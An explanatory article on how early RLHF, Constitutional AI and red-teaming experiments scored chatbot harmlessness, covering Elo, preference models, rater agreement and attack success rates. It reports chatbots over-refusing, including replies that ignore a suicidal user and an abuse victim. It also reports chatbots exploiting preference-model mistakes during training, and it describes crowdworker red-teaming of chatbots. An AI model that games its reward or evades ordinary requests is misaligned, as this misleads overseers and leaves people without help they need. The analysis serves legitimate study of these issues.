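# What early Constitutional AI and RLAIF experiments measured about harmlessness

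## How harmlessness was scored: paired comparisons, Elo and preference models

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore reply to messages. After that first training, a model may help with a harmful request, such as planning a burglary, as readily as with a cover letter, so developers train it further. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Anthropic and Google compared two ways of making a chatbot *harmless*, one relying on people's judgements and the other on those of a second AI model. Anthropic's researchers then reported that some of the resulting chatbots were more harmless than others. This section describes the observations behind that claim.

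Harmlessness scores came mostly from workers hired online, who read two answers side by side and picked one. The researchers turned thousands of these choices into a score. It reflected which answers the raters, following their instructions, judged less harmful, rather than any harm done to people. For the most part, the researchers didn't define harm either. In Anthropic's April 2022 paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues largely let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

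### Training a model on choices

Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, shifting its behaviour while keeping most of what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning, the model writes an answer, receives a number as a reward, and changes slightly so that highly rewarded answers become more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people indirectly. Workers choose between pairs of answers, researchers train a second model, called the preference model, on those choices, and its scores serve as the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the same procedure with an AI model making some or all of the choices. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic paper of December 2022. They showed a model a conversation, two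 possible answers and a written principle, and asked which answer was better under that principle. They used these AI choices only for harmlessness and kept human choices for helpfulness.

### One comparison, step by step

A worker types a message to a chatbot and sees two answers, labelled A and B. In the harmlessness task, the message is usually a provocation, such as a request for help planning a bank robbery. The worker picks an answer, the conversation continues from it, and the worker types again. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. There is no fixed list of questions, so every conversation is different. When the purpose is to compare two chatbots, each writes one of the answers. Anthropic's researchers developed this comparison for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They randomised which model appeared as A, in case workers favoured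 one position, and slowed the faster model to the speed of the slower one so that workers could not easily recognise either.

The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred the chosen answer. In April, Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure, and they weighted the rest equally.

A worker's choice between two answers can be used in two ways. In a test of two chatbots, it counts as a win for one of them, and the wins add up to a win rate. As training data, it becomes a pair of answers, one marked better and one worse. In the April harmlessness data, workers picked the *more* harmful answer, and the researchers treated the other as the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth, because people make them under instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry, and reasonable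 people may disagree.

### From wins to Elo

A win rate describes one pair of models. To put many models on one scale, the researchers borrowed the Elo system from chess, which gives every player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If model A leads model B by Δ points, the predicted share of comparisons that A wins is

$$P(A\ \text{wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

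For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10⁻⁰·²⁵ is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is 0.64, A should win about 64 of every 100 comparisons. (The main text of the April paper omits the minus sign from this formula, which then gives 64% only if you enter the lead as a negative number. The appendix version matches the one here.) Conversely, 64 wins and 36 losses give a lead of 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points.

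| Elo lead | Lead in preference-model score | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |

With more than two models, the researchers looked for the set of scores that made the observed wins and losses most probable. These estimates can be quite imprecise. If 100 comparisons split 64 to 36, the standard error of the Elo lead is about 36 points. Even that figure assumes that the comparisons are independent, and four choices by the same worker in the same conversation are not.

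Using a single scale also assumes that one score per model is enough to predict people's choices. Suppose A beats B in 88% of comparisons and B beats C in 88%. Each lead is worth about 350 points, so the scale implies that A beats C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the true figure in such a case to be lower, since people's choices need not follow a single scale. A lead between two models that workers compared directly is therefore better evidence than one inferred from a chain of other comparisons.

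### Preference models

An Elo score belongs to a whole chatbot. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the chatbot writes in training, and in April the Anthropic researchers trained on roughly half a million prompts, far more than their workers could have judged one by one. The preference model fills this gap. It is a language model altered to output one number, r, at the end of an answer. For each pair in the training data its error, or loss, is

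$$L = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{worse}}-r_{\text{better}}}\right)$$

If the two answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the answer workers preferred scores two units higher, and rises to 2.13 if that answer scores two units lower. Training reduces the loss, so answers that workers tended to pick end up scoring higher than the ones they passed over. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, and the preference model never receives a label meaning "this answer is acceptable".

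The difference between two responses' preference-model scores, r, also gives the predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is chosen. The formula is the same as Elo's, except that it uses base e and no divisor, while Elo uses base 10 and divides the difference by 400. One unit of r therefore equals about 174 Elo points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), which is the conversion given in the April paper. A one-unit lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 73%.

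Bai and colleagues called the two kinds of score conceptually interchangeable, but used Elo scores for workers' actual choices and preference-model scores for predicted choices. Their results support keeping the two separate. The predictions were reliable on new comparisons similar to the training data. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. The predictions were less reliable when used to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. The researchers split their data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one of the two as the reward for training chatbots. Early in training, both preference models gave the chatbots similar scores. Later, the one used as the reward consistently gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the chatbots had begun to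 exploit its mistakes. When workers compared successive versions of a chatbot directly, the Elo gains were also well below what the preference model had predicted, although a good part of that shortfall came from differences between the training prompts and live conversations.

Preference models can prefer the worse answer. Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a search, while the other gave a fluent explanation with errors in it. The researchers considered the first one better, but their preference models strongly favoured the second. A rise in preference-model score is thus weaker evidence than a rise in Elo. Some of the results in *Constitutional AI* are preference-model scores, and Bai and colleagues themselves advised interpreting them with caution.

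### A scale without a zero

Only differences in Elo scores are meaningful, as *Constitutional AI* notes. Adding 500 points to every model's score changes no predicted win rate, so zero can be set wherever is convenient. One chart in the paper sets it at the score of the model before reinforcement learning. A preference model's zero is also arbitrary for each prompt, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning. The size of a gap between scores depends on the formula assumed to relate scores to win rates. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) makes the stricter point that paired choices alone establish only an order, with no distances.

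A chatbot can score well above another on harmlessness and still help with most dangerous requests. Suppose two chatbots each receive the same 100 dangerous requests. Chatbot A refuses 30 and gives usable help with the other 70. Chatbot B refuses 2 of the same 30 and helps with 98. Suppose also that workers always prefer a refusal to dangerous help, and choose at random when both chatbots refuse or both help. A wins the 28 comparisons in which it alone refuses, plus about half of the remaining 72. That gives it about 64 wins and a lead of about 100 Elo points.

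If chatbot C refuses all 100 requests and chatbot D refuses 72, C wins 28 comparisons outright and half of the other 72. That again gives C 64 wins and a 100-point Elo lead, so the Elo gap alone can't distinguish this pair of chatbots from the previous pair.

The Elo lead also depends on how undecided cases are treated. If the workers had marked the 72 even requests as too close to call, the April procedure would have discarded them. A would then have won all 28 remaining comparisons, and no finite Elo lead corresponds to a 100% win rate.

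The gap does not provide an absolute score, one that depends on the answer itself and not on its rival. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, warn that without such a score, one risks picking the "least bad" of several unacceptable answers. They therefore let people reject every answer on offer. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the odds that people choose it over rejecting them all, and a score above zero means the answer is good enough. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that a model fitted to comparisons must also mark one of two harmless answers as the more harmful. In the Google study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had raters judge each answer separately for harmlessness because so many answers were equally safe.

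*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an experiment at Peking University, reports both kinds of score for the same chatbots. The researchers put a small open model, Alpaca-7B, through three rounds of training. Its harmlessness Elo, based on human comparisons, rose by about 238 points from a baseline they had set at 1,000. Workers also labeled answers as safe or unsafe one at a time, and the unsafe share on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. If workers had chosen at random between answers with the same label, as in the invented example, that fall would have produced a lead of about 194 points, so they presumably also had preferences between such answers. A much more harmful chatbot could have made the same 238-point gain over its own baseline. Dai and colleagues also used the safe and unsafe labels to train the model that scored harmfulness, so that harmful answers should score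 above zero and harmless ones below it.

Absolute scores also have problems. One worker may call a response "slightly harmful" while another calls it "harmful", a difficulty Bai and colleagues raised about the 0-to-4 ratings they collected alongside their comparisons. A figure like 2.45% is also specific to the prompts used to measure it.

### Average harmlessness, robustness and depth

Because a harmlessness score, relative or absolute, depends on the prompts, it differs from two other properties that people often take it to measure.

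*Average harmlessness* is how harmless a chatbot is across the full range of prompts in a test. Anthropic's workers were often trying hard to provoke the model, but the score averages over all of their attempts. If a worker finds a wording that works every time, it affects only a few of the comparisons behind that average.

*Adversarial robustness* is how well a model keeps to safe behaviour when someone searches for inputs that break it. The searcher cares about the worst case and can keep trying. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, it is harmless 99.9% of the time on average, but someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Someone who learns from each failed attempt should need fewer. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges to have drawn out harmful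 output. *Constitutional AI* leaves to future work the question of whether models could become "essentially immune to red-team attacks". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to test it.

*Depth of refusal* is how much change a model's refusals survive. The change may be to the context (the text before the answer), to the output as the model produces it, or to the weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). Two chatbots might refuse the same requests in the same words and tie in every comparison, yet one might begin to comply after a little further training while the other kept refusing. Anthropic's workers could not have told them apart, because a chat window let them change the conversation but not edit a half-written answer or alter the weights.

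## April 2022: human feedback trains the baseline and rewards evasive answers

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared chatbots trained on AI feedback with chatbots trained on human feedback. They trained new models for the comparison but used the method and labeling process from their April paper. Google's researchers and many others reused the April labels. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the published dataset, counts more than 200 models trained on it. Any bad habit learned from those labels could therefore appear in many chatbots, and Anthropic's researchers had already noticed in April that their own had learned to dodge sensitive questions.

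### Who decided what was harmful

The workers came from two websites, Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and early on about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues decided whom to keep by reading workers' conversations rather than checking their labels, guessing that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge answers well. A second, larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers mainly tried to provoke harmful answers. All the Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States, and 94 of 115 respondents in a survey of the larger pool described themselves as white, so what counted as "harmful" reflected the intuitions of a fairly narrow group.

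In the written instructions for the harmlessness task, the researchers told workers to make the assistant behave badly and say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. In a later message to the regular workers, they suggested also treating factual errors on important matters as harmful, and asking nonsense questions, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta, to see whether the assistant would object. One worker might thus have marked an answer as harmful because it insulted someone, another because it helped with a robbery, and a third because it was confidently wrong, all with the same label. The researchers hoped that the variety of the conversations and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data about as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

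They collected the comparisons in three batches, as their chatbots improved:

| Batch | What wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, with a preference model choosing its best answer | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

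The starting model had 52 billion parameters. The researchers had fine-tuned it to behave as if every conversation followed a set of sample dialogues with a polite, careful assistant. In rejection sampling, the model wrote several answers to each message, most often 16, and the worker saw the one an early preference model scored highest.

The helpfulness data therefore include answers from increasingly better chatbots, while nearly all the harmlessness data come from the weakest one. (In its notes on the published dataset, Anthropic describes the harmlessness data as coming only from base models.) When a worker compared two replies to a provocation, both usually came from a model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the "better" reply was only as good as that model could produce.

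### Picking the worse answer

The instruction to pick the *more* harmful answer made this worse. Bai and colleagues used it partly because they were also studying harmful behaviour for its own sake and wanted workers to be able to trick the chatbot as thoroughly as possible. Also, some workers had got confused and made mistakes in early versions of the task, which asked them to provoke harm but then choose the least harmful reply.

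The problem is that each conversation continues from the answer the worker picked, which in the harmlessness task was the more harmful one. These conversations tended to get worse as they went along, while those in the helpfulness task, where workers picked the better answer, tended to improve. For example, if a worker asks for help with a burglary, and answer A gives a few tips while answer B declines, the worker picks A. The dataset correctly records B as the better answer, but the worker's next message follows A, so the chatbot is now in a conversation in which it has already helped with a burglary. If the worker had picked B, the next message might have argued against the refusal, and the chatbot would have had to defend it. Conversations of that kind are largely missing from the data.

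Models trained on these labels could learn what to avoid, but according to Bai and colleagues, they never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a chatbot that would explain why the request was harmful and might even try to talk the person out of it. To train one, they planned to collect new harmlessness data in which workers chose the best available reply, and they advised other developers to do the same.

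### "I can't answer that"

The workers judged that chatbots trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than chatbots trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. But earlier in the project, many of the chatbots had given the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They might recommend seeing a therapist to a user who expressed any displeasure at all.

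Bai and colleagues traced this to over-optimisation, which means pushing a score so high that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. They used a preference model to score the answers in the workers' comparisons, which gave them one typical range of scores for the helpfulness data and another for the harmlessness data. As they trained a chatbot with that preference model as the reward, they repeatedly scored its answers to new prompts of both kinds. Its harmlessness score climbed to the upper edge of the harmlessness range, where there were few examples from which the preference model could learn what a better answer would be. Its helpfulness score stayed well inside the helpfulness range. They concluded that the chatbot had too much training in harmlessness and probably too little in helpfulness.

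*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that harmlessness improved faster than helpfulness because it was much easier to learn. A chatbot can probably earn a very good score on any provocation with a reply like "I can't answer that", which only requires it to recognise that the request is harmful. To give a helpful reply, it has to know something about the subject.

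Another experiment in the April paper supports the claim that harmful prompts are easy to recognise. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the 52-billion-parameter model's internal activity as it read the helpfulness prompts and only ten harmful ones. Given a new prompt drawn at random from each dataset, the classifier scored the harmful one higher about 94% of the time. The two datasets probably differ in style as well as in harm, so part of this result may come from recognising when a worker is trying to provoke the model, a cue that a chatbot in training could also use.

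The harmlessness labels themselves also seem to have favoured unhelpful answers. A preference model trained only on these labels did much worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons, usually scoring the less helpful answer higher. Likewise, a preference model trained only on helpfulness usually scored the more harmful answer higher. Large preference models trained on a mixture could handle both kinds of comparison. When the researchers made harmlessness errors count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest preference model and by only 1.5% in their largest.

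This does not show that workers preferred a curt refusal to a reasoned one, because they probably rarely saw both together. Bai and colleagues also did not count how many of their chatbots' answers were evasive. They based their diagnosis on the preference-model scores and their own reading of the answers.

The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. That gave the chatbot less practice at refusing, but it didn't supply the missing examples of a good refusal, and the final chatbot was still evasive. To avoid showing only its best answers, the researchers had it write 17 answers to each of a set of sensitive questions, ranked them with a preference model and published the middle one. When a user asked what to do about no longer wanting to live, the chatbot said it didn't understand the question. It gave much the same answer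 to someone who asked, "Why does my aunt tie me to the radiator?" But it gave a full and sensible reply to a user who feared having caught HIV.

The first two answers contain nothing offensive and give no dangerous help, so the provocation task's instructions offer little reason to mark them down. The person asking could still be harmed by not getting an answer.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) also hypothesises that RLHF-trained models give overly conservative answers because they are over-optimised for harmlessness.

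### How often people agreed

When Anthropic's researchers labelled some of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects. The figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 58% and 68%. The researchers also suspected that this sample was unusually hard.

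If one answer in each pair really is better, and both sides find it equally often and make their mistakes independently, then 63% agreement means that each side is right about 75% of the time:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.75$$

The workers disagreed with the researchers in 37% of cases. That would be the workers' error rate if the researchers were always right, but some disagreements have no right answer. The researchers had also tried asking workers to review one another's conversations, and found that workers who discussed harder subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. The largest preference model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, although it had been trained on the workers' choices. This would be expected if some of the workers' mistakes were random and cancelled out in training.

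Crowdworkers also disagreed often in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). When they compared answers to ordinary instructions, one worker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, although the researchers had accepted only workers who agreed with them on more than 70% of a qualifying test. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in Anthropic's published dataset are noisy, meaning wrong or unreliable. That estimate measures something different from the 37% of cases in which Anthropic's researchers and workers disagreed, though the two figures are close.

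In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) deliberately added such noise to measure how much damage it does. They trained a large model on Anthropic's helpfulness labels and treated its choices as correct. They then corrupted a chosen share of those choices, trained a smaller model on the result, and had the large model judge how often the smaller model's answers beat the ones it gave before training. Each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when less than 30% of the labels were wrong, but by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were wrong. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the win rate was still above 50%.

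A noise rate of 37% would fall between those two ranges. A model can still learn a good deal from labels that noisy, but a little more noise might significantly reduce what it learns. The experiment used small models, a simpler training method than Anthropic's, and no harmlessness data, so the exact thresholds may not apply to Anthropic's models.

Noise in the preference labels can also contribute to over-optimisation. Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots against a reward model, their name for a preference model, fitted to human choices. As the chatbots' reward rose, people preferred their answers more often at first, then less often. This decline did not appear when a single version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, made the choices instead, far more consistently than people had. The decline returned when the researchers used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of their choices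 at random. They suspected that inconsistent labels had caused more errors in the reward model, which the chatbots could exploit. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) likewise reports that reward models trained on noisy choices substantially worsen the chatbots trained with them.

But noise does not explain the evasive answers very well, because random mistakes would not favour one kind of answer, and the harmlessness labels fairly consistently favoured answers that said less. More careful workers given the same instructions and pairs of answers would probably have trained the chatbots to be evasive too. Gao and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed such a bias, because any habit the workers shared would have become part of the "truth" against which the experiment measured noise.

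### What "robustness" meant

Bai and colleagues also investigated the robustness of RLHF. In the April paper, "robustness" mostly refers to whether the preference model's scores still match people's judgements after a chatbot has trained hard to raise those scores, rather than whether the chatbot can withstand attack.

Their main test was the comparison between preference models trained on separate halves of the data, whose scores drew apart after the chatbot had trained on about 150,000 samples. The researchers repeated the test with chatbots and preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger preference models held up better. (In the same runs, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of a measure of how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point.)

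This test, which involves no adversarial attacks, shows when a chatbot has begun to exploit the peculiarities of one half of the data. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that it can't reveal a fault both halves share. The same workers produced both halves under the same instructions, so both preference models would presumably give "I can't answer that" a high score. A chatbot could therefore become thoroughly evasive without the two models disagreeing.

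The researchers said in passing that their preference models were not adversarially robust, citing the pair of answers about American elections as evidence. The remark is about the scoring model, but a chatbot in training may come across its mistakes even if nobody is looking for them.

Bai and colleagues wrote that they had essentially studied the chatbots' average behaviour and had not addressed the worst case, which they named as a clear next step. They also worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that could appear in subtler situations.

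## August and September 2022: paid testers try to draw out harmful answers

The April harmlessness labels came from workers who were trying to provoke Anthropic's chatbots. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues treated such conversations as attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (August 2022) and compared how well different chatbots withstood them. They collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. According to their abstract, RLHF models were harder to attack at larger sizes, while other kinds of model were not. The researchers measured an attack's success in two ways, and only one of these measures supports that finding.

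### From plan to rating

The testers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. Before each conversation, the tester wrote a short description of the planned attack, then chatted with a randomly chosen chatbot without knowing which one it was. As in April, the tester saw two answers after every message and picked the more harmful one. The researchers asked for four turns, and most conversations lasted one to four. At the end, the tester rated how successful the attack had been, from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful").

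There were four types of chatbot, each in three sizes:

| Chatbot | How it produced its answers | Attacks at 2.7 billion parameters | At 13 billion | At 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model that had seen one sample dialogue | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | The same model with 14 sample dialogues featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
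| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 answers, and a preference model picked the two least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | The prompted model after reinforcement learning on the preference model's scores | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received nearly half of all the attacks because the researchers needed those conversations to train the preference model. That preference model then selected answers for the rejection-sampling chatbots and supplied the reward for the RLHF chatbots.

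### Two measures of success

The first measure was the tester's own rating. Most ratings fell near the two ends of the scale, more of them at 0 than at 4, and on average testers reported success in about 35% of attacks. (Anthropic's researchers later trained a scoring model on these ratings and applied it to the Constitutional AI chatbots.)

For the second measure, the preference model scored each of the chatbot's answers given the conversation so far, and the researchers kept the lowest score. If the four answers in a conversation scored 1.2, 0.4, −1.8 and 0.9, the conversation's score was −1.8. Using the average score instead barely changed the results. Ganguli and colleagues called this measure a harmlessness score "for simplicity", although they had also trained the preference model on helpfulness choices.

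The minimum score reflects the worst moment of a conversation. But the researchers averaged these minimums over all the attacks on a chatbot, so a few very harmful conversations could have little effect on the average. They therefore also published the full spread of scores, which showed that the RLHF and rejection-sampling chatbots still gave many harmful answers. In one published example, an RLHF chatbot went along with a harmful request for several turns, making up information, before it refused.

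Attacks that testers rated as more successful tended to get lower preference-model scores. The link was loose, however, with widely varying scores at every level of the rating, and the two measures led to different conclusions:

| Question | Testers' ratings | Preference-model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Were larger RLHF chatbots harder to attack? | No clear trend | Yes |
| Was rejection sampling the hardest to attack? | Yes | Yes at the two smaller sizes, but level with RLHF at the largest |
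| Was the prompted chatbot harder to attack than the plain one? | No | No, and at the largest size the plain one scored better |

The last row surprised the researchers. They had earlier found that the sample dialogues made a model's output much less toxic, especially in large models, but those tests used a fixed list of prompts. They suggested that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people who could change their approach during a conversation. If so, this is an early case of a safety measure that improved a chatbot's average behaviour on a standard test but gave little protection against people trying to defeat it.

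### Grading RLHF with its own reward

The preference-model scores favoured the RLHF chatbots from the start, because their training had consisted of raising those scores. Ganguli and colleagues concede the point in a footnote, which says that they expected these models to have "low harmlessness scores by design". (They presumably meant high scores, since a higher score on their scale means less harm.)

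The April experiments had shown that a chatbot may get a high score from the reward model because it has become less harmful, because it has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, or both.

Circularity alone would explain why RLHF chatbots scored well, but not why larger ones scored better. There are at least two possible explanations. The researchers trained each RLHF chatbot with a preference model of its own size. Larger preference models had been more robust in April, so the larger chatbots may have had a more reliable reward and actually become less harmful. Alternatively, if the researchers graded every conversation with the largest preference model, only the largest chatbot had trained with the same model that graded it. Scores could then rise with size even if all three chatbots were equally easy to attack.

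The testers' ratings offer a check, because no chatbot had trained on them. Each RLHF chatbot faced between 2,292 and 3,081 attacks. At a success rate near 35%, the standard error would be about one percentage point, or somewhat more because the same testers attacked repeatedly. A large improvement with model size should therefore have been visible, unless testers also changed their standards. After several turns with a well-behaved chatbot, a tester might count a mild lapse as a success, even if it would have seemed trivial in another conversation.

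The researchers also checked whether differences between testers could explain their results. They fitted a statistical model that accounted for each tester's skill, the website the tester came from and how harmful the written plan was, and the main results held. But this adjustment cannot remove the circularity, which comes from the score and would remain even if every tester were identical.

The preference model may also have scored the largest prompted chatbot too low. It was trained on that chatbot's conversations, in which testers had marked the answers they picked as the more harmful ones. Those same answers make up the conversations it later scored, so unless the researchers set some conversations aside, it was scoring text it had already been trained to score low. This might explain why the prompted chatbot scored worse than the plain one only at 52 billion parameters, a result that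 Ganguli and colleagues called counter-intuitive.

### The hardest chatbots to attack

Rejection sampling did best on the testers' ratings, so its success cannot be an artefact of the preference model's scores. But after reading the conversations, the researchers believed that the chatbots using rejection sampling tended to be harmless by being evasive, though they did not count the evasive answers.

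An invented example shows how rejection sampling could have this effect. Suppose the prompted model declines a certain request one time in five, and the preference model always ranks a refusal as less harmful than any other answer. If the model wrote only two answers and the tester saw both, both would be refusals 4% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. If the model writes 16 answers and the tester sees the two ranked least harmful, both are refusals 86% of the time. The prompted model is unchanged, so it hasn't learned a better way to refuse. The preference model only picks out refusals that the prompted model already produces, including curt or irrelevant ones.

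Neither the testers' ratings nor the preference model's scores would penalise evasive refusals. A tester trying to make a chatbot "say something bad" fails equally whether it replies "I can't answer that" or explains why the request is dangerous and offers a safe alternative, so a chatbot that refused everything would have come first on the testers' ratings. The preference model had learned from the same kind of labels that had encouraged evasive answers in April.

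### Did readers agree that an attack had worked?

Because the ratings are subjective, Ganguli and colleagues had other people repeat them. They drew 500 attacks on the largest prompted chatbot and 500 on the largest RLHF chatbot, and three reviewers from Upwork rated each conversation on the same 0-to-4 scale. The researchers then calculated Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that allows for agreement by chance:

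$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

P is the share of pairs of ratings that match. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

Agreement among the original tester and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32. Part of the disagreement was over degree, and the standard form of kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing as much as a 0 and a 4. When the researchers reduced the scale to yes (3 or 4) or no (0 to 2), kappa rose to 0.49. Leaving out the tester raised it to 0.55. The researchers described the agreement as "poor to fair".

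If 35% of all the yes-or-no verdicts were "yes", matching the success rate that testers reported overall, two people giving verdicts at random in that proportion would agree 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that two raters agreed about 77% of the time, and a kappa of 0.55 about 80%. By the same formula, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers in April gives a kappa of 0.26, if chance agreement was 50%. People seem to have found it somewhat easier to say whether an attack had worked than to say which of two answers was better, although the raters and the conversations were different.

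The reviewers agreed with one another slightly more than they did with the tester who wrote the attack. The tester knew the attack's aim and may have judged the answers against it, while the reviewers judged only the text. If so, the 35% success rate partly reflects how testers felt about their own work.

A single rating is therefore weak evidence about a single conversation. An average over thousands of ratings is much steadier, but it still depends on what the raters count as success. Researchers have not settled on a standard. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that counting only the top mark on a five-point scale, instead of marks of 3 and above, cut one measured success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

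### What the testers could not judge or did not try

Some testers asked for instructions for making weapons or illegal drugs. Testers needed some knowledge of explosives or chemistry to judge whether the answers were dangerous, and the researchers did not know who had it. A fluent but useless recipe could have earned a 4. On these subjects, the ratings are probably better evidence of whether the chatbot complied than of whether its answers were useful. Ganguli and colleagues proposed bringing in specialist organisations, or letting testers flag attacks that needed expert judgement.

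The attacks also covered some topics much more thoroughly than others. Reviewers tagged 1,000 sampled conversations by topic, and the most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent misconduct such as lying or cheating, and bullying. In this sample, attacks involving lying or cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Across the whole dataset, requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. The same chatbot might have looked considerably less safe if testers had tried fewer insults and more scams.

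Pay may have influenced those choices. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however long they took, so they had a reason to work fast. Some reused a single sentence, changing only a word or two each time. Such near-copies increase the number of attacks but reveal little more about the model.

While testing the chatbots informally, Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that are missing from the published dataset, including a whole class that worked on the RLHF model. They also saw no tester ask for malicious computer code, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. The researchers thought that more expert testers might have tried this. They could also have suggested it in the instructions, but had kept those open-ended to encourage creativity.

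A low success rate in this experiment therefore means that a chatbot resisted a few hundred crowdworkers, most of whom tried for only a few turns. Staff found weaknesses in the RLHF chatbot that those workers had missed, and researchers later used software to search for such weaknesses far more persistently.

### Sparrow and the rate of broken rules

In September 2022, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented a chatbot called Sparrow. DeepMind also paid people to attack its chatbot, but gave them a more specific task, which was to trick it into breaking written rules. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes rules such as "don't make threatening statements" and "don't make hateful or insulting comments". Other rules covered harmful advice and claiming to be human. Raters considered each rule separately.

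The researchers used these conversations to train a "rule model", which estimated whether an answer broke a rule. They trained a second model on people's choices between answers to the same question, and used both models in reinforcement learning. Anthropic, by contrast, had used one preference model for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

After training, participants could still get Sparrow to break a rule 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often, which would be about 24%. These percentages measure how often an attack worked, which an Elo lead does not. At 8%, someone making nine independent attempts would more likely than not get Sparrow to break a rule at least once.

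Sparrow's 8% and Anthropic's 35% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Sparrow was four times safer. Anthropic's figure pools four types of chatbot, and nearly half of the attacks were on one with no reinforcement learning. It also counts whole conversations, in which a tester might see eight answers over four turns. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, about 34% of such conversations would contain at least one harmful answer. The definitions of failure differ too. Sparrow broke a rule if it claimed to be a person, which an Anthropic tester might not have considered harmful.

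Written rules give raters a narrower question. It should be easier to decide whether an answer contains a threat than whether it is "bad", though raters could still disagree about what a rule against harmful advice covers. However, an answer can be harmful without breaking any rule on the list. Anthropic's reviewers had a similar problem when they sorted attacks by topic, and often used "Other" even with 20 tags to choose from. DeepMind called its rules preliminary and said that a better set would need input from experts and the people affected.

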